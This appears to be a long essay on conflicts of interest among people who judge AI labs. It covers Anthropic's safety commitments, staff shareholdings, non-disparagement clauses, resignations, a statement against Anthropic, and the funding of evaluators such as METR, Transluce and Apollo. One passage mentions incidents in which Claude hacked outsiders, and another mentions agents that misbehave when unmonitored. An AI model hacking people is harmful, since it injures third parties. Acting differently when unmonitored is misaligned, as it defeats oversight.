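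Outsiders are better placed to judge communication, because they can check what a lab said against what it later did. Anyone can compare the 2023 policy with the 2026 one. But this works only if both are public. Anthropic was less sure in its private risk report than in its public one, and outsiders could notice this only because METR read both.

Outsiders' ties can bias them here as well. Someone who has warned for years that labs will break their promises gains credibility whenever a vague statement turns out to have been a promise, so they may read too much into one. People who took a job or gave money because of an assurance have a reason to remember it as firmer than it was, because relying on a weak assurance would have been careless. Bias on both sides will probably be strongest where the wording is vaguest, as it was for the lawyers and auditors who judged ambiguous evidence.

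### Whether candour matters more than conduct

Some people think concerns about how a lab communicates should come first, because outsiders depend on the lab's word for nearly everything else they believe about it. Leicht says in *Anthropic Against Itself* that a trusted lab could credibly warn the world about a near-disaster that nobody else had noticed, because it sees how people use its models and has a commercial reason not to exaggerate their dangers. But Leicht thinks Anthropic's campaigning for regulation makes its evidence less persuasive, since opponents suspect it of publishing whatever helps its case. Even if it never exaggerated anything, the company may then feel pressure to publish still more alarming findings to make up for the lost credibility.

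An example with invented numbers shows why candour is valuable. Suppose a lab trains 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. If it is candid and competent, it may warn the public about 9 of the 10 and call the other 91 models safe. A model it calls safe then has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. An evasive lab with the same models calls all 100 safe, so the public learns nothing from its assurances, and the chance stays at 10%. A third lab is just as evasive but more careful, and only 1 of its 100 models is dangerous. Its models deserve more trust than the second lab's, but nobody could tell that from its assurances.

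The same example shows the limits of candour. The candid lab still has 10 dangerous models. If it releases them and no government or customer acts on its warnings, the public is better informed but no safer. Most people would prefer the evasive lab with one dangerous model, if they could tell which lab it was. Candour is most useful when somebody can stop a lab that admits to a danger, and Karnofsky's doubts about whether a pause would prompt governments to act suggest that often nobody will stop it.

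A critic argued in a long post in late 2025 that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. The post contains both kinds of concern. The critic accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety laws, which would worry the critic even if the company had announced the lobbying. The critic also accuses it of quietly removing commitments from its safety policy, and much of that complaint is about the lack of openness. The central accusation is that Dario Amodei gave early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The company later released models that did. Some employees replied that not advancing the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, and might have been a strategic priority at the time.

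The post quotes someone who listed possible explanations for that. The investors might have read too much into Amodei's words, or he might have expressed himself badly, changed his mind, chosen vague words on purpose, lied or confused himself. This person argued that listeners needn't decide which it was, because on nearly all of these explanations they should be slower to feel reassured by the next thing he says. That is a good practical rule, since outsiders can rarely establish motives, but it works less well if the investors misheard.

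One commenter on the post found it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were conspiring to deceive their staff, partly because the company had hired so many people who had left OpenAI in protest at that sort of behaviour. The commenter thought it more likely that well-meaning leaders had biased beliefs, reported things selectively without noticing, or neglected tasks. The critic accepted that this was closer to his own view. But good intentions don't remove the concern, because selective reporting can mislead readers just as badly when it is unconscious.

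Another reply objected to the word "untrustworthy" because organisations are more reliable about some things than others, and a single label hides the differences. The critic answered that an accurate summary of a complicated organisation can sometimes be simple. Others thought this argument about intentions and tone was a distraction, since Anthropic had made explicit statements and then acted against them.

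The objection to the single label seems right, and the record supports it. Thomas maintains that Anthropic keeps to its published policies while they are in force, but concedes that its record looks bad on things people took to be permanent promises. Mowshowitz no longer treats the company's commitments as binding, but he became more positive about its risk reports after reading the August one. Despite coming from different sides, they agree that Anthropic's statements about its present models deserve more trust than its promises about the future. A broken promise should therefore lower trust in the company's other promises a lot, and trust in its test results by less. The "factor of 2" wording is a reason to trust the test results somewhat less too. Anthropic had revised its policy three more times by the end of May 2026, which is another reason to treat its plans as provisional.

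Judging labs mainly by their candour would also reward those that promise least. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for what the reader saw as laughing at the idea of safety. If a lab never promises to pause, nobody can accuse it of breaking that promise, but its models may be just as dangerous. A fair comparison has to cover what each company does as well as whether it keeps its word.

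Companies may also find it easier to admit to poor communication than to poor conduct. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei answered them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled three of them better. One was a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, an explanation the company later walked back. He defended the company's spending on faster AI research as ordinary business and the dropped pause as necessary flexibility. He may be right about all of it. But a better letter would not have prevented the hacking, so a reader impressed by that admission still needs to ask why Claude was hacking people.

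## People with a job, shares, family or a rival employer at stake

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, had a family tie to the company long before he worked there. He co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of AI safety work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, he helped run it until July 2023. By then his wife, Daniela Amodei, had been president of Anthropic for about two years. A funder helps decide which critics and evaluators can afford to work, so Karnofsky had a lot of influence over who would scrutinise AI labs, including his wife's.

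### What Karnofsky disclosed

While Karnofsky was considering a move into work on safety standards for AI companies, he disclosed that his wife owned shares in Anthropic and in OpenAI, where she used to work. She had pledged, though not in a legally binding way, to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, but hadn't pledged any of her OpenAI shares. He said he regularly mentioned the conflict of interest at the start of meetings if he wasn't sure the other person knew. He thought it might limit him to giving advice without formal powers, or keep him out of the area altogether.

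His disclosures had some gaps. In another post he didn't mention the shares until a reader raised the subject, because he had expected people to assume that his wife owned a lot of Anthropic. He then added both holdings and apologised for leaving out the OpenAI one. He declined to give an amount because he thought readers didn't need it, but the amount matters. If a founder's stake were worth $10 billion, the fifth she hadn't pledged would be worth $2 billion, and she could still change her mind about the rest. Readers who know only the percentages can't tell whether the family stands to gain a comfortable retirement or an enormous fortune.

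Karnofsky objected to people who inferred his opinions from his marriage. He said people had wrongly assumed, more than once, that he agreed with Anthropic on a particular issue or wanted a particular person to take a job there. He added that he wasn't dismissing the conflict of interest or claiming that it had no effect on his views. His objection seems right, because a marriage is good evidence of a conflict of interest but poor evidence of what someone thinks about a specific question. For example, he had described the company's promise to pause as less binding than many of his wife's employees did.

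His critics worried mostly about the funder. On LessWrong, one complained that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to support anyone who wanted to stop the AI companies. This critic pointed out that its leaders had friends among Anthropic's leaders, and that Dustin Moskovitz, whose money it gave away, had invested in Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought that grantees took a slight risk by criticising Anthropic, particularly if they said it should stop, but that they could safely mix criticism with praise. He thought criticising OpenAI had become acceptable because the funder's relationship with that company had broken down. Another participant believed the funder had steered so many people into evaluations and voluntary safety policies because it was biased towards trusting labs.

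If Habryka is right, a tie can affect the judgement of people who don't have it. A researcher with no friends at Anthropic might still soften a criticism because her funder has friends there. But there are other explanations for what the critics noticed. Habryka himself attributed much of the funder's caution to Moskovitz's politics and fear of bad publicity. Someone else suggested that the funder had become more cautious after Karnofsky stepped back, which would be surprising if his marriage were the cause. Habryka also listed his own organisation among those that could no longer get the funder's money, so he had a reason to think badly of it. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so someone could check some of this by counting how much went to critics of each lab before and after Karnofsky stopped running the organisation.

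Karnofsky later left the funder to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explaining in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he no longer did much grantmaking. He then joined Anthropic, which in one respect made his position simpler, because nobody expects an employee's defence of company policy to be neutral. His conflict of interest was a bigger problem when he ran an organisation whose grantees and readers relied on it to treat every lab alike.

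### Carlsmith and the case against taking shares

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also moved from the funder to the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would help to design Claude's character and the document that sets it out. He said that communications staff at both organisations had seen the post before he published it, but that he was speaking only for himself.

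Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and a commenter asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting them. The commenter thought anyone whose work might show a model to be unsafe should, as a basic precaution, make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by saying so. Ideally they would sell their shares in other AI companies too, though these matter less because employees have more influence over the value of their own employer. Another participant expected the evidence about any single decision to be ambiguous, and thought even honourable people rationalise when it is.

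Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said that shares might bias an employee's assessment of whether a model is safe. They might also give her a reason to act badly even if her assessment was accurate, for example if she could see that Anthropic should drop out of the race but didn't want to lose the money. He thought the problem was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence.

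He accepted the shares anyway, for now. He wanted to give some of the money away, and guessed that many people in effective altruism should be glad that Anthropic's staff hadn't all refused their shares. He also acknowledged selfish reasons, including security, freedom to choose later jobs, and helping his family. Refusing shares would also leave some of the bias, because an employee who annoys her colleagues can still lose her salary. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave the company or see its shares fall, to keep discussing the question with friends and colleagues, and to give up the shares if his role or opinion changed.

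Much of this is persuasive, and few people explain their motives so plainly. The weakness is in the plan to reconsider, because a person who already holds the shares must decide whether they have become a problem, and that decision gets more expensive as the company grows. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public a year later at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Someone in his position could reduce the difficulty by saying in advance when they would sell, for example if they gained a say over whether to release a model.

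Carlsmith was also unsure which general rule to support. A lab could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay the same. If labs do neither, people who refuse shares take a very large pay cut. Expecting safety researchers to refuse shares would then make safety jobs less attractive than jobs making models more capable, especially to good researchers who care about safety but also want to be well paid.

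### Shares against friends

An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that they hardly affected his decisions. He had found it easy to pledge half of them to charity, and said that if money influenced him much, he would have put far more effort into reducing his taxes. He didn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for something commercially costly. He thought his social and professional surroundings distorted his views far more. In his view, choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much effect on how a person sees these questions as owning shares.

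Another participant pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word, but he remained confident. The advisers to buyers and sellers badly underestimated their own bias, which is a reason to think he was too sure. His tax argument is better because it is about what he did. But a person can be careless about small sums and still find it hard to believe that his company should stop.

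Giving shares away doesn't remove an employee's stake. One Anthropic employee explained that the company matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. An early employee with $2 million in shares could therefore give away $1 million and direct $4 million to charity. If she cares about the charity, she now has more reason to want the share price to rise. A colleague who had pledged half of his shares thought he would have had 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed if he had owned no shares, because other employees planned to give to much the same causes.

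The economist Bryan Caplan has gone further and argued that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money. Some comments about the labs fit this. A participant in another discussion thought the biggest obstacle to stopping a dangerous project would be the awkwardness of telling close colleagues to abandon their hard work. He pointed out that the top executives were already so rich that they wouldn't notice losing some of their money. The employee who played down his shares also admitted to several social pressures, such as not wanting to hurt people's feelings and enjoying being in the know.

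Advisers on a flat fee were biased, which gives Caplan some support, but their bias came from their role rather than from friendship. Nobody has compared the effect of friendship on judgement with that of shareholdings as valuable as those in AI labs.

Financial ties and friendships are hard to separate at a lab. Suppose an evaluator owns no shares, but each of her 20 closest colleagues owns $5 million worth. If her report leads to a delay and the share price falls by 10%, those colleagues lose $10 million between them. She might find that harder to face than a loss of her own.

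Even if friendship does more harm, this is a poor reason to keep shares. Shares are easier to give up than friendships, since a person can sell them in an afternoon and outsiders can confirm the sale. One participant sensibly concluded that people who judge safety should refuse shares and also have an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of those around them. He applied this to pessimists about AI as well, although he thought it fair to hold people to a higher standard when they work for a company whose product might destroy the world.

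There is one respectable argument that owning shares can help an employee persuade colleagues. Someone who tells them "this will cost me as much as it costs you" may be more convincing than someone with nothing to lose. The person who made it thought it applied mainly inside a company. He thought people speaking to the public should have as few conflicts of interest as possible, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in a lab's interests and many already believe that talk of extinction is good for business.

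### What former staff can say

Former employees know a lot about a lab and no longer depend on it for a salary, but many have signed documents that limit what they can say. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause, in which they promised never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. The paperwork also suggested that staff who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. It dropped the clause from its standard exit documents and released former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

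Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, was among those who had signed. OpenAI cancelled the whole agreement for some others, but it told Barnes in an email only that it would release her from the clause. The agreement could be changed only in a document that both sides signed, so she wasn't sure the email had any legal force. Her lawyers thought the release was unlikely to be enforceable.

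Barnes said fear of a financial penalty had never influenced her. She had sold her OpenAI shares in 2023 to avoid a conflict with METR's work, and it hadn't occurred to her that the company might stop her. But she thought signing the agreement had probably affected her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that labs would trust her with confidential information. A company's promise not to sue doesn't remove that reason for caution.

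In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the company had routinely included non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, under which some departing staff receive a payment. Some agreements had been unclear about whether a person could mention the clause. The company said it had never tied the clauses to shares people had already earned, was removing the clauses, and wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. This was milder than OpenAI's arrangement, since nobody risked losing earned shares. But while the clauses were secret, people who noticed that former Anthropic staff rarely criticised the company might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

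Removing non-disparagement clauses leaves most of the silence in place. Barnes explained that they matter only for criticism based on public information, because confidentiality agreements already forbid people to reveal what they saw inside. She also said a lab can informally put pressure on critics by being less keen to collaborate with them, enforcing its confidentiality rules on them more strictly, or making life harder for their friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

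Silence from former staff is weak evidence that they saw nothing wrong. If 99 in 100 would keep quiet after seeing nothing alarming, and 95 in 100 would keep quiet after seeing something terrible, a reader learns almost nothing from one person's silence. Praise from former staff also deserves some caution, because non-disparagement clauses restrict criticism but not praise, so a reader may be hearing only from the satisfied ones.

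Barnes liked one proposal for getting around this. A lab would mark certain important statements, and its employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions that the public would see beside them. She thought a promise to pause would be an excellent statement to mark. Under this scheme, outsiders might have learned much sooner that the promise was in doubt.

### Resignations and warnings from inside

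Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said that both companies were more concerned with beating each other and foreign competitors than with safety (Fortune, 2026). *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) also quotes his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed.

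A resignation is more persuasive than a complaint because the person gives something up. Coxon left his job at a company two months before it went public, although how much he gave up depends on how many shares he had already earned and whether he kept them. He criticised both of his employers, so he probably wasn't trying to help one against the other. His claim about what colleagues believe is also fairly easy to test, because they can contradict him. His claim about the companies' priorities is harder to assess, because a lab could be racing its rivals and still spend more on safety than any of them.

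Coxon's later statements deserve a little less weight than his resignation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. He had every right to, but he was already well known as a critic and had nothing more to lose by repeating his criticism.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI said in reply that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Few people could have been better placed to know whether the reports gave the public a fair picture. But "broken" could mean anything from dishonest reports to exhausted staff, so his remark doesn't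 show that any particular report was misleading.

Confidentiality may explain why these criticisms are so general. A former employee who saw something specific and shocking may have to describe it as a problem with the culture, and someone who simply came to dislike the place may describe their complaint the same way. A few resignations are also weak evidence of how common such worries are, because Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees and some of them would leave unhappy even if it were run very well. Nolan's article also draws on three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had struggled at times to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

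Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, spoke up without resigning. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, reported his personal estimate that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, and his judgement that current models posed little risk. The reassurance about current models is what his employer would like people to hear, so readers should give it less weight, as they would any claim that serves the speaker's employer. The warning was less against Anthropic's interest than it sounds, because the company itself warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. Hubinger went further by giving a number, but he did not say that Anthropic was making the danger worse, which would have been much more awkward for him.

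Such warnings may not even hurt the labs. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that when technology executives warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, people began to ask what they had to gain. A company that warns of danger may impress investors, and it may also get to help write the rules and do well under them. I think most of the researchers are sincere, because many held these views before they had a company to promote. But they could be sincere about the danger and still be wrong about whether their own lab is helping.

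Current employees seem uncomfortable speaking publicly. By late July 2026, a statement about the pace of AI development had 1,134 signatures from people at AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several other senior executives had signed it, but 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may just value their privacy, but if so many want to hide their names when senior executives have signed, others may well keep quiet when executives haven't.

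### Whether to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that safety-minded staff lend a lab their talent and good name. A critic of Anthropic has argued that the company does more damage than OpenAI in one respect, because it is better at persuading people who fear extinction to keep quiet and go along with its commercial aims. Staff who leave also get away from the salary, colleagues and shared assumptions that could be biasing them.

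The case for staying is that somebody has to do the safety work where the models are. Carlsmith argued, with considerable uncertainty, that a job inside a lab might be the most useful one he could do. If everyone who worries about extinction resigned, the people deciding whether to release a model would be those who worry least. Outsiders would also learn even less from the staff's approval than they do now, because the people most likely to dissent would have left.

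Both sides of the debate over whether to stay at an AI lab have a stake in the answer. A lab employee who concludes that she should stay keeps her job, her friends and her shares, so she should be suspicious of such a convenient conclusion. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to develop safer AI, and organisations like it would find it easier to hire if researchers left the labs. The right choice probably varies between people. Most of the arguments for staying don't apply to an engineer who makes models more capable and has no say over releases. Someone who can delay a release has a much better case for staying, particularly if she has told a person outside the company what would make her resign.

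### Ties that push towards harshness

Anthropic's founders, for example, have reasons to judge OpenAI harshly. Nolan reported that seven OpenAI employees left to start the company, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees said that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also played a part. The founders may have been right about OpenAI. But they now own large stakes in its main rival, which attracts staff and customers partly because its founders left OpenAI over safety. Their criticism of OpenAI deserves the same discount as praise from OpenAI's own executives.

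The same is true of Elon Musk, who founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic and OpenAI, and has sued OpenAI. Legum (2026) reported in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that Musk said in September 2026 that people should believe the many staff at the two companies who call their models very dangerous. His endorsement adds almost nothing to the staff's testimony, because he was relying on it and he gains if customers and governments think his rivals' models are the dangerous ones. It would have been more informative if he had singled out a danger at xAI.

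A lawsuit can make both sides less reliable, as the students who argued over a motorcycle accident showed. The person suing a lab wants money or a court order, and public anger may help them get it. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and its executives to answer questions under oath. A reader can discount what the plaintiff tells reporters and still learn a lot from the documents.

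Someone fired by a lab may have a grievance, but may also know exactly what went wrong. It helps to check whether the criticism began before the dismissal. Timnit Gebru wrote her paper on the problems of large language models before she left Google, so anger about losing her job can't have caused its conclusions. Criticism that begins only after a dismissal is harder to interpret, because the person may be taking revenge or may finally be free to talk.

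Income and standing are the most common of these ties and perhaps the easiest to overlook. Campaigners against AI companies depend on donors who dislike those companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to kill everyone. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, which will matter more if people distrust the companies' own standards. His remark is also second-hand, from an unknown number of people he happens to know. Even if he reported their views accurately, they may think this because Anthropic has the most capable models, not because they consider it the most careless.

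### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, campaigners and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Within a week it had more than 1,000 signatures.

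In 2023 the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, became a safety adviser to Musk's xAI, a rival of Anthropic, on a symbolic salary of $1 and with no shares, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reported that he chose these terms to avoid conflicts of interest, and that he expected xAI to become a leading AI company and preferred to be there helping to make its systems safe. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that he had also begun advising Scale AI, which labels data that other companies use to train models.

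The Singapore profile dates from April 2025, 19 months before the statement, so it doesn't show that Hendrycks was still advising xAI when he signed. The statement's website lists him only as the Center's director. It gives signers' job titles but no declarations of interest, so readers couldn't learn there whether he still had a role at xAI. Several other signers had ties that could make them harsher.

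| Signer | Affiliation given on the site | Possible reason to be harsh on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Adviser to xAI from 2023, without real pay or shares; the site mentions neither the role nor its end |
| Igor Babuschkin | River AI; co-founder of xAI | Helped to found a rival and may still own part of it |
| Gretchen Krueger | Harvard; formerly OpenAI | May have friends or shares at a rival, though she may equally have a grievance against it |
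| Thomas Wolf | Hugging Face | His company hosts openly shared models, which compete with Anthropic's |
| Mary Rasenberger | The Authors Guild | The Guild has sued OpenAI, and authors won a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic in 2025 |
| Andrea Miotti | ControlAI | Leads a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence |

Most of the signers on the site have no obvious tie to any lab. Many are professors of mathematics, philosophy or law. They are more independent than Karnofsky or Hendrycks, but most of them probably know little about what happens inside Anthropic, however distinguished they are in their own fields. The signers also include Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the three researchers who had criticised an article on AI policy for leaving out its authors' company affiliations. The site lists their affiliations. Asking the organisers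 to publish every signer's relevant interests as well would have been consistent with that criticism.

One way to check for double standards is to reverse the companies. Suppose an unpaid adviser to Anthropic organised a statement that xAI was not a safe company, published it the day before xAI sold shares to the public, and was listed on it only as the head of a nonprofit. Most people would want to know about his Anthropic role and would trust his overall verdict somewhat less. They should treat Hendrycks the same way. Even without pay, he could be biased by loyalty to the people he advises or by a wish to believe that his advice does some good. If he left xAI long ago, their trust should fall by less.

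The Center's account of its role was also a little misleading. The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), opened by saying that the Center had "joined" a coalition in signing. Six days later, the Center wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement. This is a small matter, especially as the contact addresses on the site belong to the Center. But "joined" made the coalition sound more spontaneous than it was, and critics would surely have noticed if Anthropic had described its own campaign that way.

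None of this settles whether the accusations are true, but readers can check several of them without trusting anyone. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause. The signers' claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is harder to defend in this case, because the company published the new policy and Karnofsky explained it at length. The verdict that Anthropic isn't safe depends much more on judgement. The signers don't define a safe AI company or name one, and they accept in their introduction that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. They consider Anthropic unique in presenting itself as a safety company.

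The range of signers is the best reason to take the statement seriously. Campaigners who want to halt AI signed it alongside accelerationists, who want to build it as fast as possible, so a single shared bias can't easily explain their agreement. But the wording may have made agreement easier. The signers accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and accelerationists could sign that because they think Anthropic wants too much regulation, while safety campaigners could sign because they think it wants too little. Constantin reported that the Center's own complaint was about lobbying to weaken safety bills.

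## Evaluators that depend on the labs they assess

Third-party evaluators depend on the lab they assess even if they own no shares in it and draw no salary from it, because the lab decides whether they get access, what they see and often what they may publish. For a reader who distrusts both Anthropic's staff and the campaigners against the company, they still come closest to being independent sources who have seen the evidence.

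The lab usually picks its evaluator, too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected. Suppose two of the ten organisations that could do an assessment are lenient. A random draw would select a lenient one 20% of the time, but a lab that knew which two were lenient could choose one every time.

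### Forms of dependence

Access is the hardest thing for an evaluator to replace. A lab that dislikes a report can, without complaint, decline to invite the evaluator back, and an evaluator who foresees this may soften the report. A redaction right, the contractual power to remove passages before publication, limits how much readers can see of the reasons for the evaluator's opinion but doesn't change the opinion itself.

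An evaluator can benefit financially from a lab in several ways. The lab may pay it a fee, which gives the evaluator reason to hope for another. The lab may also save it money by providing free use of its models. Finally, the lab's employees and investors, whose wealth rises and falls with the lab's value, may donate to the evaluator.

Evaluators and lab staff also share offices, and people move between labs and evaluators. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. Another researcher advised OpenAI on the risk that its models would manipulate people, contributed to the safety document for its model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. People also move between evaluators, and Bak-Coleman notes in his earlier post that one of METR's board members was a founding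 adviser to Transluce.

None of this shows that any finding was wrong, and someone who has left a lab may be harder on it than a stranger would be. Bak-Coleman says he is concerned with the structure, not individuals' intentions. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators called themselves "Cleaner Futures". Most people would probably trust such evaluators less, so the comparison does show a perceived conflict of interest. It is less useful for deciding how to respond, because outsiders can measure an oil company's pollution but not a model that a lab hasn't released.

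### What METR, Transluce and Apollo accept

Three of the best-known evaluators have published rules about money, and each has made a different choice.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from labs | Refuses it | Allows it with disclosure; received none in 2025 | Charges market rates |
| Donations from lab staff | Refuses them | 38% of its 2025 revenue | No specific rule in its published norms |
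| Risk the policy removes | Losing a lab's fee or an employee's donation | Secret funding, and funders who control the findings | Pay that depends on the result, and side grants |
| Risk it leaves | Losing access and free tokens; donors who invest in labs | Losing donors whose wealth depends on a lab | Losing the next contract |

METR's policy is the strictest about cash, though its ban on donations from lab employees doesn't mention investors. According to its website, its donors include foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that much money, it could buy tokens for publicly available models if a lab stopped giving them away, but it couldn't buy a lab's internal data or unreleased models at any price.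 METR's dependence on access therefore seems much more serious than its dependence on free tokens.

Transluce reports its dependence more precisely than the other two. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it was unrestricted, meaning the donors didn't say how Transluce should spend it. Transluce refuses any funding that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and it had done no paid evaluations as of that update.

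These rules remove the crudest kind of influence. But an organisation that gets almost a third of its income from one company's staff has reason to care whether those employees keep giving and whether their shares hold their value. It has less reason to worry when there are many donors, because fifty employees are unlikely to all stop giving over a harsh report, while a single large donor might. Some people at Anthropic give to evaluators because they are worried about what their employer is building, so the donors may also want harsh reports.

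Transluce's figures could understate the connection, because Transluce counts a donor as a lab employee only if they worked there when they gave the money. Someone who donated the day after resigning wouldn't count, even if the whole donation came from Anthropic shares and they still owned millions of dollars' worth.

The donations also tie Transluce to rivals of the labs it evaluates. When it evaluates OpenAI, for example, it has received less than a fifth as much from OpenAI's staff as from Anthropic's. Transluce promises to disclose, with each set of findings, any funding from the lab in question, that lab's immediate competitors, or the employees of any of them. It also takes anyone off an evaluation who works for the lab or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. Staff must report other conflicts, and Transluce then decides whether to recuse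 the person or check their work more closely.

Apollo's approach is closer to an accountant's. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) argues that evaluators should get fair pay for their work, at least until the field finds something better. Apollo refuses side grants, investments and pay that depends on the outcome, so a lab can't reward it for a particular finding. But the lab can still hire someone else next time, and the auditors and expert witnesses in the experiments leaned towards whoever had hired them even without a bonus for a favourable answer.

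Apollo's business has also changed since it published those norms. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but has a stated public purpose. It says it also develops a product for monitoring AI agents. This could push its judgement the other way, since finding that agents misbehave when unmonitored would help it sell that product. METR has a milder version of the same incentive. Its donors give because they think advanced AI may be very dangerous, and they might give less if METR kept finding that it wasn't.

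### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the most detailed example so far of an evaluator working inside a lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or a little over half a year's work for one person. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

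Anthropic gave METR figures on the main stages of training and the computing power used in each, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Brinsa adds that the evaluators got benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to those models, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR was therefore working from records Anthropic had produced. There is no sign that the records were false, but METR had warned after an earlier review of Anthropic in 2025 that its own methods at the time wouldn't hold up against a company trying to game them.

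In mid-October, before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's. They got company equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to the headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company wouldn't be able to silence them. Anthropic has given up any veto over publication. But METR's report appeared three weeks after the announcement without most of its best evidence, so a company evidently doesn't need a veto to keep a great deal from the public.

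Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. In return, METR could reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It could also state its main conclusions about risk freely. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

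That reason may well be sincere, and it is a safety reason if one thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. It is also the reason any company would give for protecting trade secrets. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

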